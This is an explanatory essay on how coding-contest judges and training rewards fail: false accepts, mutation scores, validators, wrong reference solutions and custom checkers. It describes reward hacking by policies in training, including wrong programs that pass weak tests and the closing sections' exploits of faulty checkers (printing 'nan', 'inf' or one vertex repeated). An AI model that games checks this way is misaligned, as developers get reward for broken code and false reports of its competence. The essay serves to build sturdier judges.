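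A majority can be wrong, for instance if most contestants misread the problem statement in the same way. But for each programming language, more than 95% of the programs agreed on at least 80% of the inputs that exposed a fault, and the researchers checked the remaining cases by hand. They later removed some C++ programs whose errors came from uninitialised variables. That left 3,043 wrong programs on 324 problems, about 36% of the problems they had been able to test.

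Only 0.6% of the accepted programs were wrong, so an "Accepted" verdict was nearly always correct. This low rate is less reassuring for training, because a policy may have hundreds of attempts per problem to find a wrong program that passes, and more than a third of the problems had at least one.

The true rates are probably higher, because random inputs miss many faults. For the run-sum problem, a generator that chose the length and every number uniformly would produce an all-negative list about once in 200,000 tries. A hundred such inputs would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the zero-start program. Comparing outputs would also miss programs that give correct answers too slowly. The researchers found few new wrong programs after about 95 inputs, which shows only that more inputs of the same kind would add little.

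Coverage would have given little warning of these errors. Of the wrong programs, 88.2% had full line coverage and 78.9% had full branch coverage, presumably measured by running the site's tests on the wrong programs themselves. Such high coverage is easy to reach because the wrong programs in the cleaned dataset averaged about 42 lines and their problems had about 28 original tests each. Coverage also can't reveal a case the programmer forgot, because the program has no line for that case that could show as unused.

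The mutation score was more demanding, but 32.5% of the wrong programs still had a perfect one. If the mutants were copies of the wrong programs, then for about a third of those programs, no single change of the kinds tried would have fixed the error. A mutant that fixed the error would have given the same answers as the wrong program on all the site's tests, so it would have survived and brought the score below 100%, unless someone mistook it for an equivalent mutant. *TrickyBugs* also notes that a wrong program and its repaired version may differ in more than one line.

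For the other two-thirds, at least one mutant survived, which could have alerted an organiser to a gap in the tests. But if mutants of correct programs usually survive the same tests too, an organiser would spend most of the time investigating false alarms.

### Test sets made for models

Developers who train models often lack the organisers' tests and have to make their own. DeepMind did this for AlphaCode, an early model for contest problems, and released the collection as CodeContests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that the false-accept rate was 62% before the developers improved the collection. They made new tests by changing existing inputs, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. These tests, together with some filtering of the problems, reduced the rate to 4%. Two other widely used collections, APPS and HumanEval,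 also had many false accepts.

The 62% is so much higher than AtCoder's 0.6% partly because the AlphaCode developers checked programs sampled from a model rather than written by contestants. They note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false-accept rate. A model that fails a thousand times and then passes once may well have passed by luck. Repeated sampling is therefore more likely than a contestant to get a wrong program past the tests, even before training rewards passing.

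The tests for many CodeContests problems still accepted slow programs after the improvements. Small changes to a short input usually give another short input, so tests made this way do little to catch slow programs.

EvalPlus (2023) extended the tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. It produced more tests through what *CodeHacker* (2026) calls type-aware input mutation, which changes an input but keeps its type, so a list of numbers becomes a different list of numbers. Mutation analysis, by contrast, changes programs to find out how good the tests are. The extended collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are still used as benchmarks. For contest problems, newer collections such as CodeContests+ and HARDTESTS (produced by the HARDTESTGEN pipeline) have largely switched to generators that a language model writes for each problem. These generators can deliberately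 produce long lists and other extreme inputs.

Language models also miss some kinds of input when they write tests. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to write unit tests for 895 complex Java functions. A unit test calls one function and compares the result with an expected value. The tests that ran successfully included, on average, more than 93% of the relevant true and false values. But they tried an empty input in only 38.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative input in only 23.8%.

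Shi and colleagues compare this with human testers' habit of concentrating on normal inputs. Coverage can hide the gap, because a program often runs the same lines for positive and negative numbers. Contest statements usually rule out missing inputs, and often empty ones, but they frequently allow negative numbers. A model that rarely tries negative inputs could easily write a test set that accepts the zero-start program.

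### Does a high mutation score make a reward safe?

Mutation analysis relies on two assumptions that Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out in 1978. The first, called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers make small mistakes, so a wrong program is usually close to a correct one. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch every small fault will also catch larger ones, which are mostly combinations of small ones.

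One could argue that a high mutation score makes a reward safe because the policy's wrong programs are nearly correct, the mutants contain the kinds of fault that separate those programs from correct ones, and tests that catch these faults singly also catch them together. Tests that kill nearly every mutant should then reject nearly every wrong program, so the policy would earn little reward for anything but correct code.

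The claim that wrong programs are nearly correct is plausible for human contestants, because they are trying to solve the problem. Even so, a third of the wrong AtCoder programs apparently could not be repaired by a single mutation. Contestants also choose different algorithms, so a program may be one mistake away from a correct solution and still look nothing like the reference solution that a setter would mutate.

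The claim is much weaker for a policy in training. Training rewards programs that pass, however far they are from correct. For example, the models that listed the eastbound trains by name had no general rule that a small correction could have fixed. A policy that has learned from human code will write many nearly correct programs at first, so mutants are a reasonable guide to its early errors. They become a worse guide as training produces programs that pass in other ways, which is most likely on problems the policy cannot solve.

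Mutants may also lack the right kinds of fault. The overflow and the slow program show two such gaps, and the evidence on whether mutation scores predict real-bug detection is mixed. Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests found that the scores were poor predictors when the test sets compared were the same size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods. Each method had a known bug and a corrected version.

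When the models were given the corrected version, mutation scores and some kinds of coverage helped show which models wrote better tests, largely regardless of test set size. Coverage was no longer reliable when the models were given the buggy version. Mutation analysis did not apply in that case because it requires tests that pass on the original program, which would have excluded the tests that exposed the bug.

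Contest setters are in the better position because they can make mutants from a reference solution they trust. But the favourable result concerns regression testing, which aims to catch bugs that later changes introduce into working code. A submission's author has usually never seen the reference solution, so there is less reason to expect the submission's faults to look like small edits to that solution.

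The coupling effect is the easiest of the assumptions to accept. Two small faults can cancel out on one input, but they rarely do so on every input in a varied test set. However, the effect applies only to programs whose errors are combinations of small faults. It doesn't cover a table of stored answers, because such a table can't sensibly be described as a correct solution with several small mistakes.

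The last step, from killing most mutants to withholding most undeserved reward, fails even if the mutants are realistic. Let $a(w)$ be 1 if program $w$ passes every test and 0 if it does not. Let $\pi(w)$ be the share of the policy's wrong programs that are copies of $w$, and $M$ the set of mutants that are not equivalent to the reference solution. Then

$$1-\text{TNR}=\sum_{w}\pi(w)\,a(w),\qquad 1-\text{mutation score}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}a(m).$$

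Both expressions give the share of wrong programs that pass, but the mutation score weights every mutant equally, while the TNR weights each program by how often the policy writes it. Suppose the tests kill 98 of 100 mutants. If a policy wrote the mutants equally often, the tests would accept 2% of its wrong programs, but if all its wrong programs were copies of one surviving mutant, the tests would accept 100% of them. Training can move the policy from the first case towards the second, which lowers the TNR but leaves the mutation score at 98%.

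### Finding missing tests, and training models to write them

A low mutation score is more informative than a high one. A surviving mutant that is not equivalent is a false accept that anyone can inspect, and any valid input that kills it is a useful new test. For example, killing the `best = 0` mutant requires an all-negative list, which the tests lack. Mutation analysis also needs only a reference solution and some tests, so setters can use it on a new problem before anyone submits a program.

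Researchers have begun to reward models that write tests for killing mutants. In *MIST-RL* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues train a model to write unit tests one after another. Each new test earns reward for killing mutants that no earlier test killed, with more for mutants in complicated parts of the code. A test that kills no new mutants is penalized, and the penalty grows as the test set gets longer.

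Their mutation tool changes arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators, assignments, constants and signs, but never data types. In one problem, the function must decide whether a list can be sorted by moving numbers from one end to the other. One mutant skips the case where a single move is enough. A test with the list 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 missed this mutant, but the trained model wrote a test with the list 2, 1 that caught it.

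On HumanEval+, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for tests by CodeRM-8B, the specialised test-writing model it was trained from. The trained model also used fewer tests, 6.1 per problem instead of 7.6. Without the rule that only new kills count, its score fell to 65.1%. Without the growing penalty, it wrote more than twice as many tests.

The gain was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of several candidate programs, which is closer to a judge's job. With ten candidates per problem, they picked a correct program for 48.8% of problems using the trained model's tests and 45.7% using CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. With 20 candidates, the difference was two problems.

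A third model, Qwen3-14B, had a mutation score of 58.7%, higher than CodeRM-8B's, but its tests were worse at choosing correct programs. With 20 candidates, they picked a correct one for 55.5% of problems, against 61.6% for CodeRM-8B's tests.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write a whole test set at once. The basic reward is

$$q=0.2\,c+0.8\,m,$$

where $c$ is the share of tests that the reference solution passes and $m$ is the mutation score. A test set earns a bonus for being short only if no other in its group is at least as good on both quality and length and better on one of them. The training method also gives more credit to the parts of the output that did the most work. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, it reinforces the text of the first test and discourages the other two.

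This scheme does not reward coverage. Models that write tests can reward hack too, and a test can raise coverage by running a function and checking only that it returns something, not that the answer is right. Huang and colleagues expected a model to exploit this if coverage were rewarded. A mutation score is harder to inflate this way because a test must detect a difference in behaviour to raise it.

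On a collection of Python library functions, Ockhamareto killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. A version of MIST-RL that Huang and colleagues trained from the same base model killed 31.3% with 4.7 tests.

Their result on CodeContests is more relevant to judging because it used wrong programs that human contestants had submitted instead of mutants. Ockhamareto's tests rejected 44.6% of these programs, MIST-RL's 32.4% and the untrained model's 11.6%. So learning to kill mutants of library functions helped a model catch real mistakes in contest programs.

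More than half of the wrong programs still passed. The reference solution also failed almost four in ten of Ockhamareto's tests on this collection, which is usually a sign that the model wrote the wrong expected answer. Contest setters avoid this error by computing the expected answers with the reference solution.

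## Valid inputs and trusted answers

Adding tests can catch more wrong programs, but a faulty test can also reject correct ones. A program must pass every test, so an extra test can only turn passes into failures. The TNR therefore never falls, but the TPR can. A test is faulty if its input breaks the constraints in the problem statement or its expected answer is wrong.

The good solution to the run-sum problem starts `best` at −1000, which is safe only for valid lists. On a faulty test containing only the number −5000, it prints −1000, while another correct program, which starts `best` at the first number in the list, prints −5000. Both solve the problem as stated, but the judge must fail at least one of them. On an empty list, the good solution prints −1000, the other correct program crashes because there is no first number, and the zero-start program prints 0. If the reference solution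 also printed 0, this test would pass the zero-start program and fail both correct ones.

### Checking the inputs

Contest setters catch invalid inputs with a validator, and Codeforces requires one for every problem on its site. Its guide recommends testlib, a C++ library that keeps validators short. If the first line of a run-sum input gives the length of the list and the second line gives the numbers, this is a complete validator:

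```cpp
#include "testlib.h"

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerValidation(argc, argv);
    int n = inf.readInt(1, 200000, "n");
    inf.readEoln();
    inf.readInts(n, -1000, 1000, "a");
    inf.readEoln();
    inf.readEof();
}
```

Each `read` command takes the next piece of the input and stops with an error if that piece breaks the rules. For an empty list, the error would be that `n` is 0, which is outside its allowed range. The validator also rejects a stray space or a missing line break, because a correct program can rely on the stated format and may crash on a test that departs from it.

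Some constraints take more work to check. For instance, if every point in an input network must be reachable, the validator has to search the network. Setters run the validator on every test and fix or discard any input it rejects.

The guide warns that experienced setters make mistakes too, citing the 2007 ICPC World Finals. Wang and colleagues recount that a setter's error there left an incorrect test in Problem J. The results site CPHOF lists only ten problems for that final, so the setters did not have an unusual number to check.

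ICPC's *The 24th ACM International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2000) gives more detail about a similar failure in Orlando seven years earlier. Problem F's statement guaranteed strongly connected data, meaning that one could get from any point to any other by following the links in their given direction. The secret data apparently broke this guarantee. Programs that relied on it could fail even though they did everything the statement asked, while programs that did not rely on it still passed. In *Problem F* (2000), an email to the teams' coaches, Poucher explained that the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved the more general problem in only 17 minutes.

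Two judges had each solved the problem in three languages, and all six solutions had passed on the contest machines two days earlier. A third judge looked through the data during the contest and saw nothing wrong. The solutions presumably handled the general case too, so they agreed on the answer to an invalid input. A validator that checked the connections would have rejected that input.

The organisers repaired the data, judged Problem F again, and based the final standings on each team's better result from the two rounds of judging. A training run is harder to correct, because by the time someone finds a faulty test, its verdicts have already changed the policy. Undoing their effect means going back to an earlier copy of the model.

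Invalid tests sometimes do no damage. After one of its contests, the University of Waterloo withdrew five inputs that violated the problem specification and retested every submission without them. No verdict changed, because every program that had failed on an invalid input also failed on a valid one.

### A generator and a validator that correct each other

Before CodeContests+, the tests in CodeContests had no validators, and AlphaCode's developers relied on agreement among 30 correct solutions. When Wang and colleagues ran validators on all 1.18 million of these generated tests, only 67.1% passed. A language model wrote the validators, and some of the rejected inputs may have broken only a rule about spacing, so the share of harmful tests may be smaller than a third. Still, the result shows again that agreement is a poor test of validity. Every correct run-sum program gives the same answer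 for a list containing only 5000, even though the problem statement forbids that input.

To build CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues first removed unsuitable problems, such as those with no correct submission or no stated limits on the input, leaving 11,690 of the original 13,610. They then gave each problem statement to two agents, which are language models that can run code and revise their work.

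The generator agent lists the constraints and considers the mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a program that produces inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it. For the run-sum problem, one command might request a short random list and another a list of 200,000 negative numbers. Using a program makes large tests possible, because a language model could not reliably type out 200,000 numbers. Running the same command with a different random seed also gives a new test of the same kind.

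The validator agent reads the same statement and writes a validator, which must accept the statement's sample inputs. If it rejects one, the agent sees the error and tries again. The system then runs the generator's commands and passes each input to the validator. When an input fails, the generator agent receives the reason and, where possible, the line number, and revises its program until every input passes. Finally, a reference solution computes the expected answers.

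The sample inputs can show that a validator is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. If the validator agent overlooks a constraint, its program still accepts the samples, and Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect the omission.

The validator they print as an example has a gap of this sort. The problem is to colour a map whose countries are polygons, and the statement guarantees that no two countries overlap. The validator rejects two countries if a corner of one lies strictly inside the other or if their borders cross. Two countries with the same square outline pass both checks because their corners and borders coincide. Correct programs could disagree about such a map. The statement lists each country's corners counter-clockwise, so real neighbours trace their shared border in opposite directions. A program that uses this to find neighbours would conclude that the two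 identical squares are not neighbours.

*AutoCode* describes a pipeline that tests its validators for leniency as well. A language model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 invalid ones that a small change would make valid. For the run-sum problem, the invalid inputs might include a list with one number too few or a list containing 1,001. The model then writes three validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. This can expose a validator that misses a constraint, but not if the model also did not account for that constraint when it wrote the 40 inputs.

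### Measuring the result with 1.72 million submissions

To measure TPR and TNR, Wang and colleagues needed programs already labelled correct or wrong. CodeContests includes tens of millions of labelled submissions by human contestants. For each problem, the researchers drew up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions. They kept the 10,166 problems with at least 10 of each, a total of 1.72 million submissions. With about 200 tests per submission, the experiment took more than 300 million program runs.

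On over 4,000 of these problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs (TPR) and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones (TNR). Anyone who checked only the TNR would have rated these tests highly. Wang and colleagues blame the low TPR on the invalid inputs and the lack of custom checkers for problems with several right answers.

Such a problem would add little to training. In most groups, every program would fail, and if wrong programs were as likely to pass as correct ones, $J$ would be zero.

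The largest version of CodeContests+ has almost twice as many problems whose TPR and TNR are both at least 90% as CodeContests does, with about as many tests per problem (98 on average). Even the smallest version, with 25 tests per problem, has over 80% more such problems than CodeContests.

### Four kinds of input and a vote on the answers

HARDTESTS covers 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites. It uses GPT-4o to write both the validators and the inputs, given each problem's statement and a reference solution. It instructs the model to check any constraint that follows "It's guaranteed that", unless the check would take too long or make the code too complicated. The pipeline then makes up to four kinds of input, shown here with what each might add to the run-sum problem.

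| Kind of input | How the pipeline makes it | For the run-sum problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model writes 10 short inputs itself | Lists much like the sample |
| Random | The model writes a generator, which runs 20 times | Long lists of random numbers |
| By type of answer | For answers such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a generator for each, which runs 10 times and replaces the random kind | Not needed, because the answer is a number |
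| Targeted | The model describes flawed programs and writes generators for inputs that would defeat them, each of which runs 10 times | Lists of only negative numbers |

A problem from AtCoder shows why random inputs are not enough. Given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that tried every starting square and walked from each until the ground rose. On random heights each walk soon ends, so the program was fast enough to pass. On a targeted input where the heights descend all the way, nearly every walk was long and the program was too slow.

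To get the expected answers, the pipeline collects up to eight programs written by human contestants or tutorial authors and runs them on all the inputs. If two programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the answers on which they agree.

He and colleagues applied this process to 32,500 problems that had at least one reference solution, and it worked for 81.9%. For 6.62%, every supposed reference solution was wrong, so even a program published as correct needs checking. For another 5.85%, the vote removed every answer, and for 3.72% the pipeline produced no valid input.

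The 90% rule can discard the inputs that reveal a wrong reference solution. Suppose the two reference solutions for the run-sum problem are the good solution and the zero-start program, and 5 of 100 inputs contain only negative numbers. The programs agree on the other 95, which satisfies the rule, so the pipeline would discard the only five inputs that expose the zero-start program. When two reference solutions disagree on a valid input and only one answer can be right, at least one program is wrong, so it would be better to investigate the disagreement than to drop the input.

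### From error rates to precision

These pipelines try to raise the TPR and the TNR together. A simpler form of the earlier precision formula shows how much each rate matters. If a share $q$ of the policy's programs is correct, then a share $q\cdot\text{TPR}$ of all its programs is correct and passes, while a share $(1-q)(1-\text{TNR})$ is wrong and passes. Dividing the first share by the second gives

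$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{1-\text{TNR}}.$$

The left side is the number of deserved rewards for each undeserved one. The first fraction on the right depends only on the policy, and the second measures how well the judge separates that policy's correct programs from its wrong ones.

For a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.86, the second fraction is 0.96/0.14, or about 6.9. If half the programs are correct, the judge gives 6.9 deserved rewards for each undeserved one, and precision is 0.87. If only 5% are correct, the first fraction falls to 1/19 and precision to 0.27, so almost three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong programs. Raising the TNR to 0.96 would lift precision to 0.56, while raising the TPR to 1.00 instead would leave it at 0.27. On hard problems, precision therefore depends mainly on rejecting wrong programs, but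 a higher TPR still matters because it lets more correct programs earn reward.

This helps explain the large differences that He and colleagues found on hard problems. They compared their tests with those of TACO, another large collection of contest problems, whose inputs a language model had written directly. They ran both test sets on the same programs, which included samples from three models and human submissions. The table shows precision on problems rated 4 or higher on a seven-level difficulty scale. The last column is calculated with the simpler formula from the TPRs they report, and $q$ cancels because the programs are the same for both test sets.

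| Source of programs | Precision with TACO | Precision with HARDTESTS | Wrong programs TACO accepts for each one HARDTESTS accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.8% | 55.9% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34.1% | 59.7% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 82.4% | 2.1 |
| Human contestants | 62.2% | 64.2% | 0.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model solves few problems at this level, so even a small false-accept rate produces many undeserved rewards. If 2% of its programs were correct, for example, TACO's precision of 17.8% would correspond to a TNR of about 91.5%, and HARDTESTS' precision of 55.9% to a TNR of about 98.5%.

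Most of the improvement came from the inputs that generators produced. With only the direct inputs, HARDTESTS' precision for this model was 8.0%. Adding the random inputs and those chosen by type of answer raised it to 47.7%, and adding the targeted inputs raised it to 55.9%. The TPR stayed at 95% throughout, so the extra tests caught more incorrect programs without failing more correct ones.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. The TPRs for the 7-billion-parameter model were 90%, 95% or 100%, depending on the tests, which suggests that this group contained very few correct programs. The researchers checked whether the models' programs were correct by submitting them to Codeforces. They submitted half of the programs for problems on which the test sets disagreed, but sampled only 5% of the problems on which the sets agreed. Unless they corrected for this imbalance, all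 the test sets will look less accurate than they are.

The advantage of HARDTESTS over TACO shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom and disappears for human programs, where HARDTESTS accepts slightly more wrong programs. The share of correct programs cannot explain this, because it cancels out in the last column. He and colleagues point to slow programs, which the large inputs in HARDTESTS are good at catching. Slow programs made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs but only 14.9% of the human ones. The human programs also came from a different selection of problems, which may explain part of the difference.

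### An independent comparison

*AutoCode* compares its tests with four earlier collections on 7,538 problems, using 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

| Tests | False accepts | False rejects | Precision if 50% are correct | Precision if 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 87% | 27% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 89% | 30% |
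| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 86% | 25% |
| HARDTESTS | 12.1% | 25.8% | 86% | 24% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 96% | 55% |

CodeContests has the lowest false-accept rate of the four earlier collections, but it also fails almost half of the correct programs. Some of its apparent strictness probably comes from invalid tests that fail correct and incorrect programs alike. Much of this problem does not show up in precision. If 50 of 1,000 programs were correct, CodeContests would reward 27 of them and HARDTESTS would reward 37, even though CodeContests has slightly higher precision.

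HARDTESTS and TACO have similar false-accept rates here, as they did for human programs in He and colleagues' experiment. This comparison includes no programs written by models, so it may undervalue HARDTESTS as a training judge.

AutoCode's verdicts agreed with the official ones 91.1% of the time, while none of the other collections exceeded 81.0%. On a separate set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, agreement reached 98.7%, with 1.3% false accepts and 1.2% false rejects. The two results are hard to compare because the second set used programs written by language models instead of people, and GPT-5 built the tests instead of o3. The second result is more relevant to training, since a policy is also a language model. Even at these error rates, about 20% of accepted programs would be wrong if only 5% of all submitted programs were correct.

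Choosing the best of three validators contributed little to this result. When GPT-5 wrote the validators, skipping that step raised false rejects by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Removing the refined instructions to the model raised false rejects more, to 2.9%. The selection step may help weaker models more, since they make more mistakes for it to catch.

### When the reference solutions are wrong

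A validator cannot check whether an expected answer is right. *A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025* (2025), an account by a proctor at an ICPC regional contest in North America, describes a problem that the judges apparently got wrong. In each round of an election, the candidates with the fewest votes drop out, and the program can reassign their votes. The aim is to give the runner-up a majority in as few rounds as possible. The obvious strategy is to give the runner-up every available vote.

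One team asked the judges about an election with 3, 7, 8, 9, 80 and 100 votes. The obvious strategy takes four rounds. But if the 3 votes for the last-placed candidate go to the candidates with 7 and 8, three candidates are tied on 9. All three drop out in the second round, and their 27 votes take the runner-up from 80 to 107, a majority of the 207 cast. The judges seem to have missed this in their solution. Two of the strongest teams, both from MIT, struggled with the problem, while others passed at the first attempt with the flawed strategy. The proctor believes the organisers later rejudged the problem and accepted almost every solution.

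A policy trained on this problem would learn the mistake, because programs with the flawed strategy would always pass and correct ones would fail if any test exposed the difference. If every wrong program used that strategy, $J$ would be −1, the worst possible value.

More reference solutions help only if they make different mistakes. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, two will both be wrong on only one problem in 10,000. But people often overlook the same case, especially when a simple strategy looks convincing, and their programs then give the same wrong answer. Reference solutions taken from a contest site have also all passed the same tests, so they can share any fault those tests miss. If the tests contain no all-negative list, several programs that start from zero could become reference solutions and outvote the correct one.

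Language models can sometimes find such errors. In a Codeforces blog post, nkamzabek describes how GPT showed that a strategy for a contest problem was wrong, and how the problem's published explanation turned out to use the same strategy.

### Answers without a trusted solution

Contest setters often check a fast solution against a slow, simple one. The slow program for the run-sum problem would suit this check because it is hard to get wrong and fast enough on short lists. On the list −3, −1, −2, it would print −1 and reveal the error in the zero-start program, even if other reference solutions had the same fault. Trying every way of passing on the votes in a small election would also have revealed the flaw in the election strategy.

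The same idea can supply answers for problems with no reference solution. He et al. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a slow solution, a validator and generators for ten small but awkward inputs. The slow solution computed the expected answers for those inputs. An eleventh test used the largest allowed input and had no expected answer, so any program that finished in time passed it.

They compared this with a method in which the model writes 20 inputs and their answers directly, and any test that a second model's solution fails is discarded. On 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per problem, the false accept rate was 17.67% with the slow solutions and 32.49% with the direct answers. False reject rates were low for both, at 2.19% and 2.59% respectively.

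A false-accept rate of 17.67% is still high. One likely reason is that the only large test checks a program's speed but not its answer. A program whose sums overflow on long lists would pass that test even with a wrong answer.

*AutoCode* uses slow solutions to check problems invented by a language model. The model writes the statement, a fast solution and a slow one. The pipeline keeps the problem only if both solutions give acceptable answers on every test, apart from tests on which the slow one runs out of time. This raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. Because the same model wrote both solutions, some of the remaining errors may come from a shared misreading of the statement. A slow solution by a person or a different model would have a better chance of exposing such a mistake than another one by the same model.

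## Checkers for problems with more than one right answer

Even with valid inputs and trusted answers, a judge can reject a correct program, because many problems have more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a topological order, which lists the vertices (points) of a directed graph so that every edge (one-way link) leads from an earlier vertex to a later one. If the vertices are tasks, for example, each task comes after the tasks it depends on. A graph with $n$ vertices can have up to $n!$ such orders, which for 20 vertices is about $2.4\times10^{18}$. A judge can't store them all, so it needs a checker that tests whether the order a submission prints is valid.

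Estimates of the share of contest problems that need a custom checker range from about 15% to 30%. In *HARDTESTS*, He and colleagues had to generate a special judging function for 25.4% of the problems. In *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed one. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 34,757 Python problems, and it labeled 14.57% as needing one. The share is similar in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), where 6 of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad needed custom checkers.

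### Three inputs and five verdicts

After reading the test input, the submission's output and the jury's answer, a checker written with testlib returns one of the verdicts that Zlobober lists:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The output is correct, in the right format and, where it matters, the best possible |
| Wrong Answer | The output is incorrect |
| Presentation Error | The output breaks the required format (Codeforces is replacing this with Wrong Answer) |
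| Partially Correct | The output earns some of the points |
| Fail | The checker has broken down, the jury's answer is wrong, or the submission's answer is better than the jury's |

The Fail verdict indicates a fault on the organisers' side. If a problem asks for the largest sum and a submission finds a larger one than the jury did, the jury's answer can't be right. Wrong Answer would penalise the contestant for the jury's mistake, and OK would hide it, so the checker returns Fail to alert the jury to investigate.

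### One function for both answers

Suppose the run-sum problem asks for the sum and also for the positions of the first and last numbers in the run. The submission then makes a claim that the checker can test. Zlobober recommends putting this test in a single function, usually called `readAns`, and using it on both the submission's output and the jury's answer. Here `a` holds the list and `n` its length:

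```cpp
int readAns(InStream& s) {
    int claimed = s.readInt(-200000000, 200000000);
    int first = s.readInt(1, n);
    int last = s.readInt(first, n);
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = first; i <= last; i++)
        total += a[i];
    if (total != claimed)
        s.quitf(_wa, "the run adds up to %d", total);
    return total;
}
```

The rest of the checker compares the two results:

```cpp
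int jury = readAns(ans);
int submitted = readAns(ouf);
if (submitted < jury) quitf(_wa, "a larger sum exists");
if (submitted > jury) quitf(_fail, "better than the jury");
quitf(_ok, "correct");
```

The function adds up the run and returns that total, so a submission can't pass by printing only the right sum. A checker that compared only the printed sums would accept the right sum with any run, so a submission could pass after doing half the task. cplib's *Checker*, a guide to a similar library, applies the same rule to shortest paths, where the checker recomputes the length from the path instead of accepting the printed length.

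The jury's answer goes through the same test. If it contains an error, testlib turns the Wrong Answer verdict from `readAns` into Fail, because the fault is in the jury's file. Using one function for both answers also avoids duplicate code, which can become inconsistent when someone changes the output format.

This pattern would have stopped the earlier program that printed the number 1,000 two hundred thousand times, because a submission can only point to numbers in the list, and a total above the jury's gets Fail instead of OK.

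Zlobober warns that without limits in its `readInt` calls, a checker may treat a list of length −5 as an empty list, or crash when a submission prints a position far outside an array. A training system should not reward outputs that cause such crashes. In ScaleBox, a checker exits with code 0 to accept an output and code 1 to reject it. Python also exits with code 1 on an unhandled error, so an output that crashes the checker this way gets no reward.

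Some problems need an interactor, a program that exchanges messages with the submission while it runs. For example, the submission might have to find a secret number by sending queries such as whether it is larger than 50, and the interactor would answer and count the queries. CodeElo supports interactive problems, but Wang and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes no special handling for them.

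### Two checkers that accept wrong answers

Here is the main part of a plausible checker for topological orders. It records where each vertex appears and then compares the positions at the two ends of every edge:

```cpp
vector<int> pos(n + 1);
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    pos[ouf.readInt(1, n)] = i;
for (auto [u, v] : edges)
    if (pos[u] > pos[v])
        quitf(_wa, "%d comes after %d", u, v);
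quitf(_ok, "valid order");
```

Suppose a graph has three vertices and one edge, from 1 to 2. The output "1 2 2" puts vertex 1 at position 1 and vertex 2 at position 3, so the edge passes and the checker accepts the output, although vertex 3 is missing. The checker's author assumed that every vertex appeared exactly once and didn't write a test for that.

A submission can exploit this further by finding a vertex with no outgoing edges, which every graph with a topological order has, and printing it $n$ times. All the other vertices then keep their initial position of 0, so no edge starts at a later position than it ends, and the program passes every test without sorting the vertices.

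The repair is to reject repeats while reading:

```cpp
int v = ouf.readInt(1, n);
if (pos[v]) quitf(_wa, "vertex %d appears twice", v);
pos[v] = i;
```

If the output has $n$ numbers between 1 and $n$ and none appears twice, none can be missing.

The second example concerns decimal numbers, where correct programs may differ in the last digits. A checker in Python might allow an error of one millionth:

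```python
if abs(float(output) - float(answer)) > 1e-6:
    return False
return True
```

Python accepts the text "nan" as a number. It stands for "not a number", the result of undefined operations such as dividing zero by zero. The difference between nan and the jury's answer is also nan, and every ordering comparison with nan is false. The checker therefore never reaches `return False` and accepts "nan" on every test.

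Turning the condition round, so that the checker accepts only when the error is at most one millionth, fixes this case. It does not fix every version. Some checkers allow an error proportional to the size of the numbers, and if the author includes the submission's own number in that calculation, the output "inf", for infinity, gives an infinite error and an infinite allowance. Infinity is at most infinity, so the checker accepts. A safer repair also requires an ordinary finite number:

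```python
x = float(output)
return math.isfinite(x) and abs(x - float(answer)) <= 1e-6
```

Proportional tolerances can also let wrong answers through when the correct answer is a whole number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. On the run-sum problem, a checker with a tolerance of one part in a million would accept errors of up to 200 on the largest sums.

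### How training finds the gap

A policy can discover by accident that a faulty checker accepts "nan". In C++, a program that divides 0.0 by 0.0 usually keeps running and prints "nan". Suppose 15 of 16 programs for a hard problem print wrong numbers and the last one divides zero by zero on every test. Only that program passes, so training makes the faulty calculation more likely. A later program may simply print "nan", which is easier to write and works on every problem whose checker has the same fault. About a fifth of the problems that ScaleBox identified as needing a checker, roughly 1,100, involve decimal tolerances. If a language model wrote the checkers for all these problems and made the same mistake in each, one line of code would earn reward on every problem.

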